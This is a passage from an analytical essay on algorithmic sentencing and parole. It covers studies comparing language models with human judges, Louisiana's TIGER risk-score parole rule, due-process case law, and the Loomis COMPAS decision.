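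An algorithm's sentences could also be checked against sentencing guidelines, which typically combine the seriousness of the offence with the offender's record to give a range. But a guideline is itself someone's decision about how much to punish. For more than two decades, American federal law treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, until Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. Software that matched the old rules perfectly would then have been badly inaccurate under the new ones, although the crimes hadn't changed. And because guidelines give a range, matching them can't show which sentence within it is right.

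Consistency, or treating like cases alike, does not make sentences just, since a system that gave every thief a life sentence would be consistent. It also requires deciding which cases are alike. The two men who broke jaws are alike in age, record and the injury they caused, but they differ in what most people think matters.

Ryberg proposes that an algorithm does better than a judge if its sentences are preferable according to the best ethical theory of punishment. He adds that nobody can apply this test yet, because philosophers disagree about the theory and most theories give little guidance on how much to punish. A theory may require a longer sentence for robbery than for theft without settling whether robbery should get two years or five. He concludes that, except where the algorithm's proposals are plainly absurd, we can't tell when it is good enough to replace a judge. We also can't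 tell whether judges who take its advice sentence better than judges who don't.

Without a standard for comparing software with judges, nobody can show that either is better. The lack of a standard therefore supports the case for human judges less than it may seem to.

### The same file, different judges

Some sentencing errors are visible even without a standard for the right sentence. If two judges read the same file and one gives 3 years and the other 20, at least one of them is badly wrong.

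In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. For one extortionist, the sentences ran from 3 years with no fine to 20 years and a fine of $65,000. The judges never saw a defendant and knew that nobody would serve these terms, so they may have taken less care than usual.

When a court assigns cases at random, lasting differences in judges' average sentences must come from the judges. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this method to study American federal courts. Before national guidelines took effect in the late 1980s, two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in average sentence length. Afterwards they differed by about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. These figures understate the disagreement, because two judges with the same average may be harsh towards different defendants.

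Not all of this variation is arbitrary, since one judge may care more about rehabilitation and another about deterrence, but a defendant's sentence still depends on which judge they happen to get. Other influences cannot be justified. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state's leading college football team unexpectedly lost.

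The most famous finding of this kind, and the least secure, comes from a 2011 study of about 1,100 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso found that the share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65 per cent, fell nearly to zero, and returned to about 65 per cent after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

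Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come up in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who did worse anyway, usually came last. The original researchers replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that ordinary time management could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would fill the end of the session with quick refusals. Scholars still cite the study, as *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) does, but the case against human consistency is stronger without it. Fatigue may well affect judges, though probably not enough to lower the parole rate from two in three to almost zero.

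### Language models on the bench

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a case file and write a judgment. Several researchers have given them cases that human judges had already decided.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 American federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. The researchers also varied whether a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point, supported the lower court. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons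 discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its decisions followed precedent rather than sympathy, the opposite of the judges' decisions and much like those of law students in the same experiment. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

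Posner and Saran think the judges did better. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Their evidence is that the model decided like a student, and students presumably judge less well than judges do. But that presumption needs a standard of good judging, which is missing. The example also fits their view poorly, because whether a man is likeable has nothing to do with whether a court convicted him correctly. The judges' departure from the rules therefore looks more like favouritism than wisdom. At sentencing, by contrast, the law often requires the judge to consider an offender's character and circumstances, and a model that followed the law would have to consider them too.

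Human judges don't depart from the rules in a consistent direction either. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and this time no sign that sympathy did. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a test of AI models on a problem of this type, in which the court must work out which state's or country's law applies. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules correctly every time.

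AI has done worse on other legal tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal body, and the examiners found "cardinal errors" of legal logic in answers that looked sound at first reading. Those were 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about later ones.

The largest experiment, reported in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions in six sets of short fictional cases. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, whereas the models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made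 them somewhat less rigid, slightly more than Posner and Saran had managed. So these models follow whichever instruction they get rather than being committed to rules as such, and the person who writes the instruction makes the choice between law and justice that a judge would otherwise make case by case.

In all this work, models vary less than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, and the models' answers varied much less than the people's. *Generative Gap Filling* found that models from different developers disagreed with one another much less than people did.

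Yet a model can be consistent and still unfair. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested whether features of a case were associated with the length of the sentences that models proposed. In one category, 9 of 25 features were associated with the sentences proposed by GLM 4, a Chinese model, though the statistical test was loose enough to flag two or three by chance. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for biases known from research on people. Prestige, especially credentials, influenced the models less than it influences people, but the models showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have suffered a wrong. A judge's bias affects the people who come before that judge, whereas the bias of a model used by every court would affect everyone, though it would also be easier to detect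 and correct.

### Writing the values in beforehand

A supporter of sentencing by machine can accept that forecasts don't settle sentences, because sentences involve value choices, and still argue that the legislature should make those choices in advance. It could rank the purposes of sentencing, set a range for each crime, say how much youth or provocation counts, and allow risk to change the sentence by up to a fifth. The software would then apply this scheme to everyone. Voters could read the scheme and argue about it, which they can't do with judges' private leanings.

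This is a good reply, and guidelines already partly put it into practice. It would be enough if the only worry were that machines have no values of their own.

Applying the scheme to an individual case takes more than arithmetic. The scheme might reduce the sentence of anyone who acted "under serious pressure". Someone must then decide whether the cousin's threats were serious, which depends on what he said, what he had done before, and how much courage the law should expect of a 20-year-old. That last question requires a small value judgement, and defining "serious" would only move the judgement into the wording of the definition.

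Cases also turn up that the drafters didn't foresee. Suppose the scheme adds two years for entering an occupied home at night. A woman breaks into her former partner's flat at 3 a.m. because he has kept their diabetic son's insulin and won't answer the door. The drafters were thinking of frightened householders and probably would not have wanted the extra years here. They could add an exception for medical emergencies, but the next unforeseen case will be different. A general instruction to depart from the rules when they would produce injustice would cover every such case, but whoever applied it would have to make the judgement that the scheme was meant to settle.

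Human judges don't always make exceptions when they have room to. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law compels her to set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the models they tested were poor at weighing a rule against the justice of a case, but they tested only three, and a model might learn to handle exceptions with better training. The need for judgement in individual cases rules out a fixed formula but not a machine, unless there is some further reason why a person should make the judgement. Posner hints at one when he says of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

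### Parole after the punishment is over

Parole decisions can come much closer to depending on risk alone. A judge in England and Wales who passes a life sentence normally sets a minimum term for punishment and deterrence. Once the prisoner has served it, the Parole Board decides whether protecting the public still requires his detention. The two men who broke jaws would have had different minimum terms, but if both had served them and posed the same risk, the difference in their blame would no longer be a reason to treat them differently.

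Many American parole boards must consider the prisoner's crime or record as well as his risk of reoffending. A board may therefore refuse parole to a low-risk prisoner on the ground that he deserves more punishment, and a forecast of reoffending can't show that this judgement is mistaken.

Even where only risk counts, somebody has to decide how much is too much. Suppose a parole board keeps in prison everyone who has a 5 per cent chance of committing a serious violent crime. If the forecast is right, the board holds 19 people who would not have committed such a crime for each one who would. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the crime is, how long the detention lasts, and whether supervision outside prison could protect the public as well.

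Parole at least allows researchers to check forecasts against what released prisoners go on to do, but they don't always do so. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study of 150 cases, instead compared the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions. Agreement with those decisions is no better a standard for parole than for sentencing, and released prisoners' later conduct is a better one for the part of the decision that concerns risk.

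## Being heard by the person who decides

To get a real hearing, a prisoner must be able to put his side to whoever decides his case, and what he says must be able to change the result. He doesn't get one if he speaks only to a clerk, or if the judge has already signed the order before listening to him. Even a prisoner with a hopeless case can get a real hearing if the decision is still open when he speaks to the person making it.

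### Who has to listen

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the rates that selling agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, under a statute that entitled them to a full hearing. An examiner took the testimony, and the agents complained that the Secretary had signed the order without considering it. The Court held that the Secretary didn't have to attend the hearing, and that his staff could gather and sift the evidence, but that he had to weigh it himself. In the second *Morgan* ruling (1938), it threw out his order because the agents had not had a full hearing. Three years later, however, it told judges not to question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision, so outsiders can rarely check whether an official has met the duty to listen.

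*Morgan* interpreted one statute, but the Constitution also guarantees prisoners due process. How much of a hearing they get depends on what they stand to lose. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), which concerned two parolees whom Iowa had returned to prison without a hearing, the Supreme Court held that a state must tell a parolee which rules it thinks he broke and show him the evidence. He must be able to speak in person, call witnesses and normally question the witnesses against him, before a neutral body that gives written reasons. States do not always comply. *Federal judge orders changes to Arkansas parole revocation process* (KTLO, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary order against Arkansas, where parolees said the state had denied them fair hearings.

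The Court has been much less generous to prisoners still waiting for parole. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979), a Nebraska case, it distinguished losing freedom one has from not getting freedom one wants, and said that no state has to offer parole. If a state's law promises release unless the board finds a reason against it, as Nebraska's did, the state owes the prisoner some process, but an informal hearing and a statement of reasons are enough. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), two California prisoners argued that the evidence did not support keeping them in prison. The Court declined to look at the evidence because the men had spoken at their hearings, seen their records and received reasons, which was all the Constitution required.

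Louisiana's prisoners can't rely even on that, because the state supreme court has ruled that Louisiana's parole statutes "do not create an expectancy of release" (quoted in Alagood, 2015, *Parole Release Hearings*), so the due process guarantee has little to protect.

The distinction between losing freedom and not getting it may be a sensible limit on what federal courts supervise, but it matters less to the moral argument. Whether the board revokes a man's parole or refuses it, five more years in prison are the same to him, and his original sentence allows them in both cases.

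### Hearings as protection against mistakes

To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped a man's disability benefits after reviewing his medical records and his written answers, and he wanted a hearing before they did so. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose
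- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much the extra procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost in money and staff time

The middle factor matters most, and it concerns only error. Suppose a mistaken refusal keeps a prisoner in prison for an extra year, and a hearing lowers the chance of one from 20 per cent to 15. The hearing then saves the average applicant about 18 days in prison, which a court can weigh against its cost. Now suppose that with a tool that uses only the file, the chance of a mistaken refusal is just 4 per cent, and a hearing would lower it to 3.5. The hearing now saves less than two days. If board members made more new mistakes than they corrected, hearings would increase the average applicant's time in prison. So a parole process with an accurate enough tool could pass the *Mathews* test without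 giving applicants a hearing.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, published the same year as the ruling, Mashaw objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that procedure serves. Huq quotes his complaint that the Court "views the sole purpose of procedural protections as enhancing accuracy". This is slightly too strong, because the Court also called the opportunity to be heard the fundamental requirement of due process, and the man in the case could answer in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards. A lawyer could therefore argue that everyone gets some kind of hearing and that the three factors settle only its form and timing, but the factors don't explain why everyone should get one.

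### What a hearing is for when nobody has made a mistake

In *Osborn*, Lord Reed said that prisoners should be heard out of respect for them as people whose rights are at stake. When a parole board refuses to release a man because he is dangerous, it predicts what he will do. Unlike a landslide, his conduct depends partly on what he decides, and he can tell the board what he intends and why it should believe him. If the board decides without asking him, it treats his future conduct as something that will merely happen to him.

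Mashaw gave a more psychological version of the argument in a later article, which Huq also quotes. He argued that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that a procedure that stops them "denies our self-worth". The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan gave a political version, arguing that citizens are expected to obey the law as responsible equals, and that its moral claim to their obedience depends on their having a part in decisions about their own conduct. Both versions apply whether a refusal is correct or mistaken.

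Under the dignity account, a hearing must be able to change the result, even if boards that hold hearings do no better on average than boards that don't. Otherwise a state could satisfy the account by letting prisoners record a message that nobody plays. People explain themselves in order to persuade someone, so the prisoner needs a listener who would act differently if given a good enough answer.

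### Louisiana's low-risk rule

In Louisiana, a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) now determines which prisoners can go before the parole board. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a federal grant, after a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The news organisations ProPublica and Verite News reported that it was meant to identify the prisoners who most needed counselling, therapy and job training. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the purpose was "to slow down the revolving door". Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned against early release, also spoke of a revolving door when he asked legislators to restrict parole.

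This account of TIGER's purpose omits that prison officials began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, and that LSU was praising them in 2021 as a guide to who should get out. Law students at LSU's parole clinic cited low scores on behalf of their clients. Nordyke had helped Andrew Hundley, who went to prison for a murder at 15, win parole in 2016 with a low score calculated specially for the hearing. TIGER's creators were happy for the board to rely on it, but the board could still release people with worse scores.

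Until 2024, a low-risk score made parole easier to get in Louisiana but wasn't essential. Under the earlier law, set out in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), a prisoner who met a list of conditions, including a low-risk score, needed only two votes on a three-member panel, and anyone else needed a unanimous vote. In *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), the Louisiana Legislature made the low-risk score and most of the other conditions compulsory, and required unanimity as well. The current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, allows parole "only if" the prisoner meets all the compulsory conditions. A separate law ended parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024, so the low-risk rule mainly applies to people who were already in the system.

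The rule limits what the board may grant and doesn't stop anyone from speaking to it, but officials cancel hearings that can't end in release because they would waste the board's time. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk scores when ProPublica reported, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. National experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

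Much of the older law remains in place alongside the new rule. The statute requires the board to consider a prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison. The board's regulations, which Justia reproduces, commit it to giving "every offender meaningful consideration for parole". Senate Bill 5 kept the requirement that prisoners appear for an interview before the board orders their release. A Louisiana prisoner with a disqualifying score can therefore be denied parole without a hearing, even though the board must hold one before granting it. For prisoners in parish jails, even the interview can fall short of *Morgan*, because a single member may conduct it and the others then vote without having met the prisoner.

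A prisoner can do little about his score. The inputs ProPublica lists include his crimes, his age at first arrest, his work history, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations, but nothing he has done in prison to change. The board's regulations, however, describe the tool as combining "static and dynamic factors", meaning fixed and changeable facts. Both descriptions could be true if the changeable facts affect only a separate rating of what help the prisoner needs. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about how it uses the tool.

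### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when the board scheduled his hearing for September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations count heavily in the score. He says officials told him nothing he did could change it.

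Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record. A court had given him 40 years in 2012 for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice before. But his hearing was in 2021, when the board could still parole a moderate-risk prisoner. The warden told the panel that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after he could no longer earn time off for them. One member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and whether he could prove it. Allen said he thought it was. The panel voted unanimously to release him. By the time of ProPublica's report, nearly four years later, he was sober, drove a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

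Allen's case met the condition because people with the power to release him told him the claim against him in person, and his answer might or might not have persuaded them. Alexander can't read or write, so he would have found it hard to make his case except in person. A hearing would also have let the board see that he is blind and uses a wheelchair, facts that are not among the inputs ProPublica lists.

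His case is sympathetic partly because the score seems to have missed something obvious, which is a complaint about accuracy. A test of the dignity account is a version of the case in which TIGER included his age, illness and classes and still rated him a moderate risk. He would have less reason to think the state had made a mistake, but he would still be spending five more years in prison because of a claim about him that nobody had let him answer.

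### How far the score explains the fall in parole

ProPublica found that the average number of people paroled fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the new rules took effect in August 2024. Between then and mid-December, the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' risk scores. A later ProPublica analysis found that hearings fell from 1,785 in the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 to 714 in his first two years, and releases fell from 858 to 185.

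The board therefore granted parole in about 48 per cent of the earlier hearings and 26 per cent of the later ones. At the old rate, the 714 later hearings would have led to about 343 releases. By this rough calculation, three-quarters of the fall in releases came from holding fewer hearings and a quarter from refusing parole more often.

The risk score explains only some of the missing hearings. Senate Bill 5 also required prisoners to avoid serious disciplinary offences for three years instead of one. The pool of applicants was already shrinking, because a 2017 law had made many more people eligible and the board had released a large number of them, leaving fewer to consider from 2020. The board's executive director says that people convicted of violent and sexual crimes now make up more of the prison population, which would also help to explain the refusals. The 70 cancellations are the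 clearest measure of the score's effect, though they exclude prisoners who never received a hearing date.

The refusals have other causes too. One member can now block any release, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Two of his appointees vote for parole in about 21 per cent of cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor appointed, does so nearly twice as often.

Ray Soileau was serving 14 years for punching his mother and then fighting the police who came to arrest him. At his hearing, his mother, who was ill and had one leg, begged the board to send him home to look after her. The assistant chief of the police force that had arrested him also supported his release. Four of the five members voted to release him, but the vote had to be unanimous, so he must wait five years to apply again. (The old law would also have required a unanimous vote, because he had assaulted an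 officer.) Soileau lost, but he had a real hearing, because what the board heard helped to win four votes and could have won the fifth.

Other prisoners may be less fortunate. An anonymous defence lawyer told ProPublica that the new board cares only about the crime and the victim's opposition, and that a client's achievements in prison no longer count. The lawyer had not won a parole case since the new members arrived, which may colour this view. If the lawyer is right, the members are ignoring whole categories of what prisoners tell them, much as TIGER does.

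### The exception for deportation

The Louisiana Legislature made an exception to the low-risk rule in *House Bill No. 208* (2025), which created a special panel of parole board members to release prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport. The governor and the local district attorney must approve each case, and the law excludes sex offences and the more serious violent crimes. Neither the risk score nor the rule about three years of good conduct applies.

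ProPublica described the panel's first hearings, in August 2025. Nine men appeared by video for a few minutes each, and the panel released all nine. Most said only their names and inmate numbers. Only one would have qualified for ordinary parole. One of the nine had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide.

The exception has some logic, since a deported man is no danger to people in Louisiana unless he comes back. But he may still be a danger to people elsewhere, so the legislature was evidently willing to give up some safety for other aims. The hearings also show that having people decide does not guarantee that prisoners will be heard. The prisoners appeared before three people with full authority to decide, but hardly any prisoner had a chance to say anything that mattered.

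### Challenges in court

No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk rule yet. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that it may break the Constitution's ban on increasing a punishment after the crime. Two rulings give her view some support. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes a case about a Texas rule that required two-thirds of the whole parole board to approve certain releases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana held that it might be unconstitutional to apply the rule to a man convicted in 1975, when a simple majority of a panel was enough. In *Paul Massey v. Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections* (2014), a Louisiana court stopped the state from retroactively taking away a prisoner's right to earn time off for good behaviour.

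However, a prisoner who had met the conditions for time off was entitled to it, while parole was always up to the board. A challenger would have to show that the new rule probably lengthens imprisonment, and the fall in releases might help show this. Even a victory would protect only people whose crimes predate the law, and it would not establish a right to speak before being ruled out by a score.

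A defender of the law can argue that nobody was entitled to a hearing about it, because it is a general rule. Legislatures often change people's lives without hearing from each of them, and the Supreme Court decided in 1915 that a tax increase for a whole city required no individual hearings. Louisiana could abolish parole for everyone without hearing from any prisoner, and it has now abolished it for new crimes. On this view, it can also abolish parole for prisoners above a certain score without hearing from each of them.

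But in 1908 the Court had required a hearing for property owners when a city charged each of them according to how much they had gained from a new road. The low-risk rule is closer to that case, because it applies to Alexander through a finding that he is more likely to reoffend than the law allows. If the rule instead barred everyone with two parole revocations, he could dispute little except the count, but he can contest a claim that he is dangerous.

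### Was Allen's score wrong?

Allen's success doesn't show that TIGER misjudged him. ProPublica's experts explain that a tool may correctly predict that 40 in 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40. If Allen's score meant something like that, 60 in 100 men like him would not reoffend, and he may be one of them. Reporters looking for a parolee to compare with Alexander were also more likely to choose one who had succeeded.

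Parole boards' overall results are better evidence, but they are inconclusive. According to Louisiana's corrections department, 22.2 per cent of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3 per cent of those who served their full terms. The board may have chosen safer people, parole supervision may have helped them, or both. Even if the board chose well, TIGER might have chosen equally well from the files. To find out whether hearings add anything, a researcher would have to compare moderate-risk prisoners whom the board released after a hearing with moderate-risk prisoners whom it refused. If the two groups reoffended equally often, the board would have learned nothing useful about risk from the hearings.

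That result would badly weaken the *Mathews* argument for hearings, which depends on hearings reducing errors, but it would not affect the claim that the state owed Allen a chance to answer.

### Could a machine listen?

A machine could take in testimony and revise its forecast. Suppose that 40 per cent of men with Allen's score reoffend. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the men who reoffended had kept taking classes after the classes stopped earning them time off, compared with 30 per cent of the men who did not reoffend. Of 1,000 men with Allen's score, 220 would have kept taking classes, and 40 of those 220 would reoffend. Given the warden's testimony that Allen kept taking classes, the machine should lower his forecast from 40 per cent to about 18. If the cut-off for parole lay between those two figures, the testimony would have changed the result.

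Anyone who values hearings only for preventing mistakes should be satisfied with this machine, provided that it is accurate and that prisoners don't learn to game it. A defender of the dignity account would object that nobody considers whether the prisoner is right. When Allen said that the score was wrong, he was disagreeing with it and giving his reasons. The machine would treat his statement only as evidence about him, and would look up how often men who say such things reoffend. It would treat an apology the same way.

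This is a fair criticism of a forecasting formula and of any board member who thinks "they all say that", but it may not apply to a language model. Alexander could tell one that it makes no sense to hold a 30-year-old curfew violation against a blind man in a wheelchair. The model could follow the argument, ask him about it and, if the state had given it the authority, release him for the reason he gave.

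Some people will say that a prisoner heard by a machine still has not had a hearing, because the machine does not understand him and so nobody has listened. Whether a language model understands anything is an open question, and a parole system can't wait for philosophers to settle it. Courts have never confirmed that human officials listen either, and since *Morgan* they have mostly taken officials' word for it. The objection is serious, but it makes the right to a human listener depend on a claim about machines that may be false or may stop being true.

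### Huq's doubts, and an answer

Huq thinks that the value of taking part can't support a right to a human decision. His legal argument is that even in criminal trials, American law protects the choice of a lawyer more than personal participation. Most defendants sit silently while their lawyer speaks. But the lawyer speaks for the defendant, to a judge who must consider what he says, so this shows only that a defendant can be heard through a representative. The federal rules of criminal procedure also make an exception for sentencing, requiring the judge to invite the defendant to speak personally before passing sentence, even if a good lawyer has just spoken.

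He also argues that human hearings can be degrading. A prisoner has to describe his failings to a powerful stranger who may rush him, dislike him or despise him, and some people would prefer a machine that does none of these things. The nine deportation hearings illustrate his point. But a prisoner with a right to speak doesn't have to use it. Such a right would let Alexander choose between facing the board and trusting his score, a choice he doesn't have under Louisiana's rule.

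Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", one that our children may not share. He may be right about the children, but many forms of respect depend on custom, and ignoring a custom can still be an insult. If prisoners and everyone around them understand a hearing before a person as the way a state shows that it takes someone seriously, a state that withdraws it signals that it does not take prisoners seriously. This reply supports a human listener only as long as the custom lasts.

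Huq has the most trouble with Allan's answer. He admits in a footnote that he is not sure he has a complete response to it, and says only that he does not find it compelling "as a general matter". He is probably right about that, since nobody thinks a city loses its claim to obedience because a camera issues parking fines. But the state asks far more of a prisoner, who is expected to accept years of confinement as something his fellow citizens may rightly impose on him. Allan argues that they can't expect this of a prisoner if none of them would hear what he had to say. On this argument, the listener must be human however well machines come to understand people, because a machine is not one of the citizens in whose name the state holds him. The listener need not also make the forecast. Until 2024, Louisiana's board had a TIGER score in front of it and could still ask a man like Allen whether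 the score was wrong.

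## Reasons the defendant can challenge

A member of Louisiana's parole board asked Alonzo Allen about his risk score, which gave him the chance to say it was wrong. To identify the mistake, he would also have needed to know how the score was calculated. People who call for "transparency" or "explanation" in sentencing may want the defendant to have a description of how the system works, the reasons for the decision in his own case, or a practical way to dispute that decision. A defendant can have any one of these without the others.

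### A conviction that belongs to someone else

Suppose a court uses a scoring rule that gives a defendant two points for each earlier conviction and one point for being under 25, and treats five points or more as high risk. A 23-year-old has one earlier conviction, for theft, but a clerk has also entered another man's burglary on his record. He therefore scores five instead of three, and the judge sends him to prison for two years when she would otherwise have given him probation.

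If the court gives him only a description of the system, he learns that convictions count and by how much. He can object that two points is too many, or that nobody should get a point for being young. But he has no reason to suspect a mistake, because the description is the same for every defendant and doesn't mention the burglary.

If the judge explains that she is ruling out probation because the defendant has burgled a house before and his score is high, he knows exactly what is wrong, but he may still go to prison. He also needs time to get the court file on the burglary, probably a lawyer, and above all someone with the power to correct the record and reconsider the sentence. If he had a right of appeal but no reasons from the judge, he could complain but wouldn't know which error to point to.

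Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, similarly distinguish general explanations of a system from specific explanations of one output. Their example of a general explanation comes from ADELE, a pilot system that analyses case law for Italian and Bulgarian judges and can predict how a case will end. Its users can learn how it works but not how it reached a particular prediction. Metikoš and van Domselaar think specific explanations are usually more useful for challenging a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to "meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They read this right as covering systems that assist judges.

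Even a specific explanation helps only someone who can use it. Most defendants and their lawyers cannot audit software, and some scholars use the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that disclosure alone will protect defendants. A defendant can tell when an explanation cites a burglary he didn't commit, but he would need an expert to show that a tool compares him with the wrong population.

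### The sentence of Eric Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, is the leading American case on challenging a risk score. It arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors said that Loomis drove the car, and they charged him as a repeat offender with five offences. Loomis said that he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, recklessly endangering safety and two firearms offences, on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

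The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his time under supervision), and the risk tools. The two convictions carried a maximum of 17 and a half years. Horne gave him six years in prison and five under supervision.

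Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process in three ways. All seven justices ruled against him, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Loomis mainly argued that secrecy kept him from checking the score's accuracy. Wisconsin defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, treated its formula as a trade secret. The justices replied that he could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past. According to the list, police had arrested him 12 times before, and he had gone back to custody from parole at least five times. If an answer was wrong, he could say so, and he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

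He also argued that a score drawn from data about groups had denied him an individualised sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had determined the sentence, but it thought that a judge who weighed the score along with everything else would have more information about the defendant.

Loomis's remaining objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the tool's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how. Loomis said being male might itself raise a score, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The court didn't settle the point. It held that using sex made the forecasts more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

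Wisconsin judges could therefore go on using COMPAS, but within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must now warn the judge that:

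- the developer has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study testing it on Wisconsin's population
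- Northpointe built the tool for corrections officials to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* notes that the developer of COMPAS said he didn't design it for sentencing.

These warnings give judges reason to be cautious but little guidance on how to respond. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants doesn't learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant she is sentencing.

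Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote to clarify that judges may "consider" a COMPAS score but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also thought the justices didn't understand COMPAS well enough. At oral argument they had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had still refused to let Northpointe file a brief, even though, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

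### Secret pages and a secret formula

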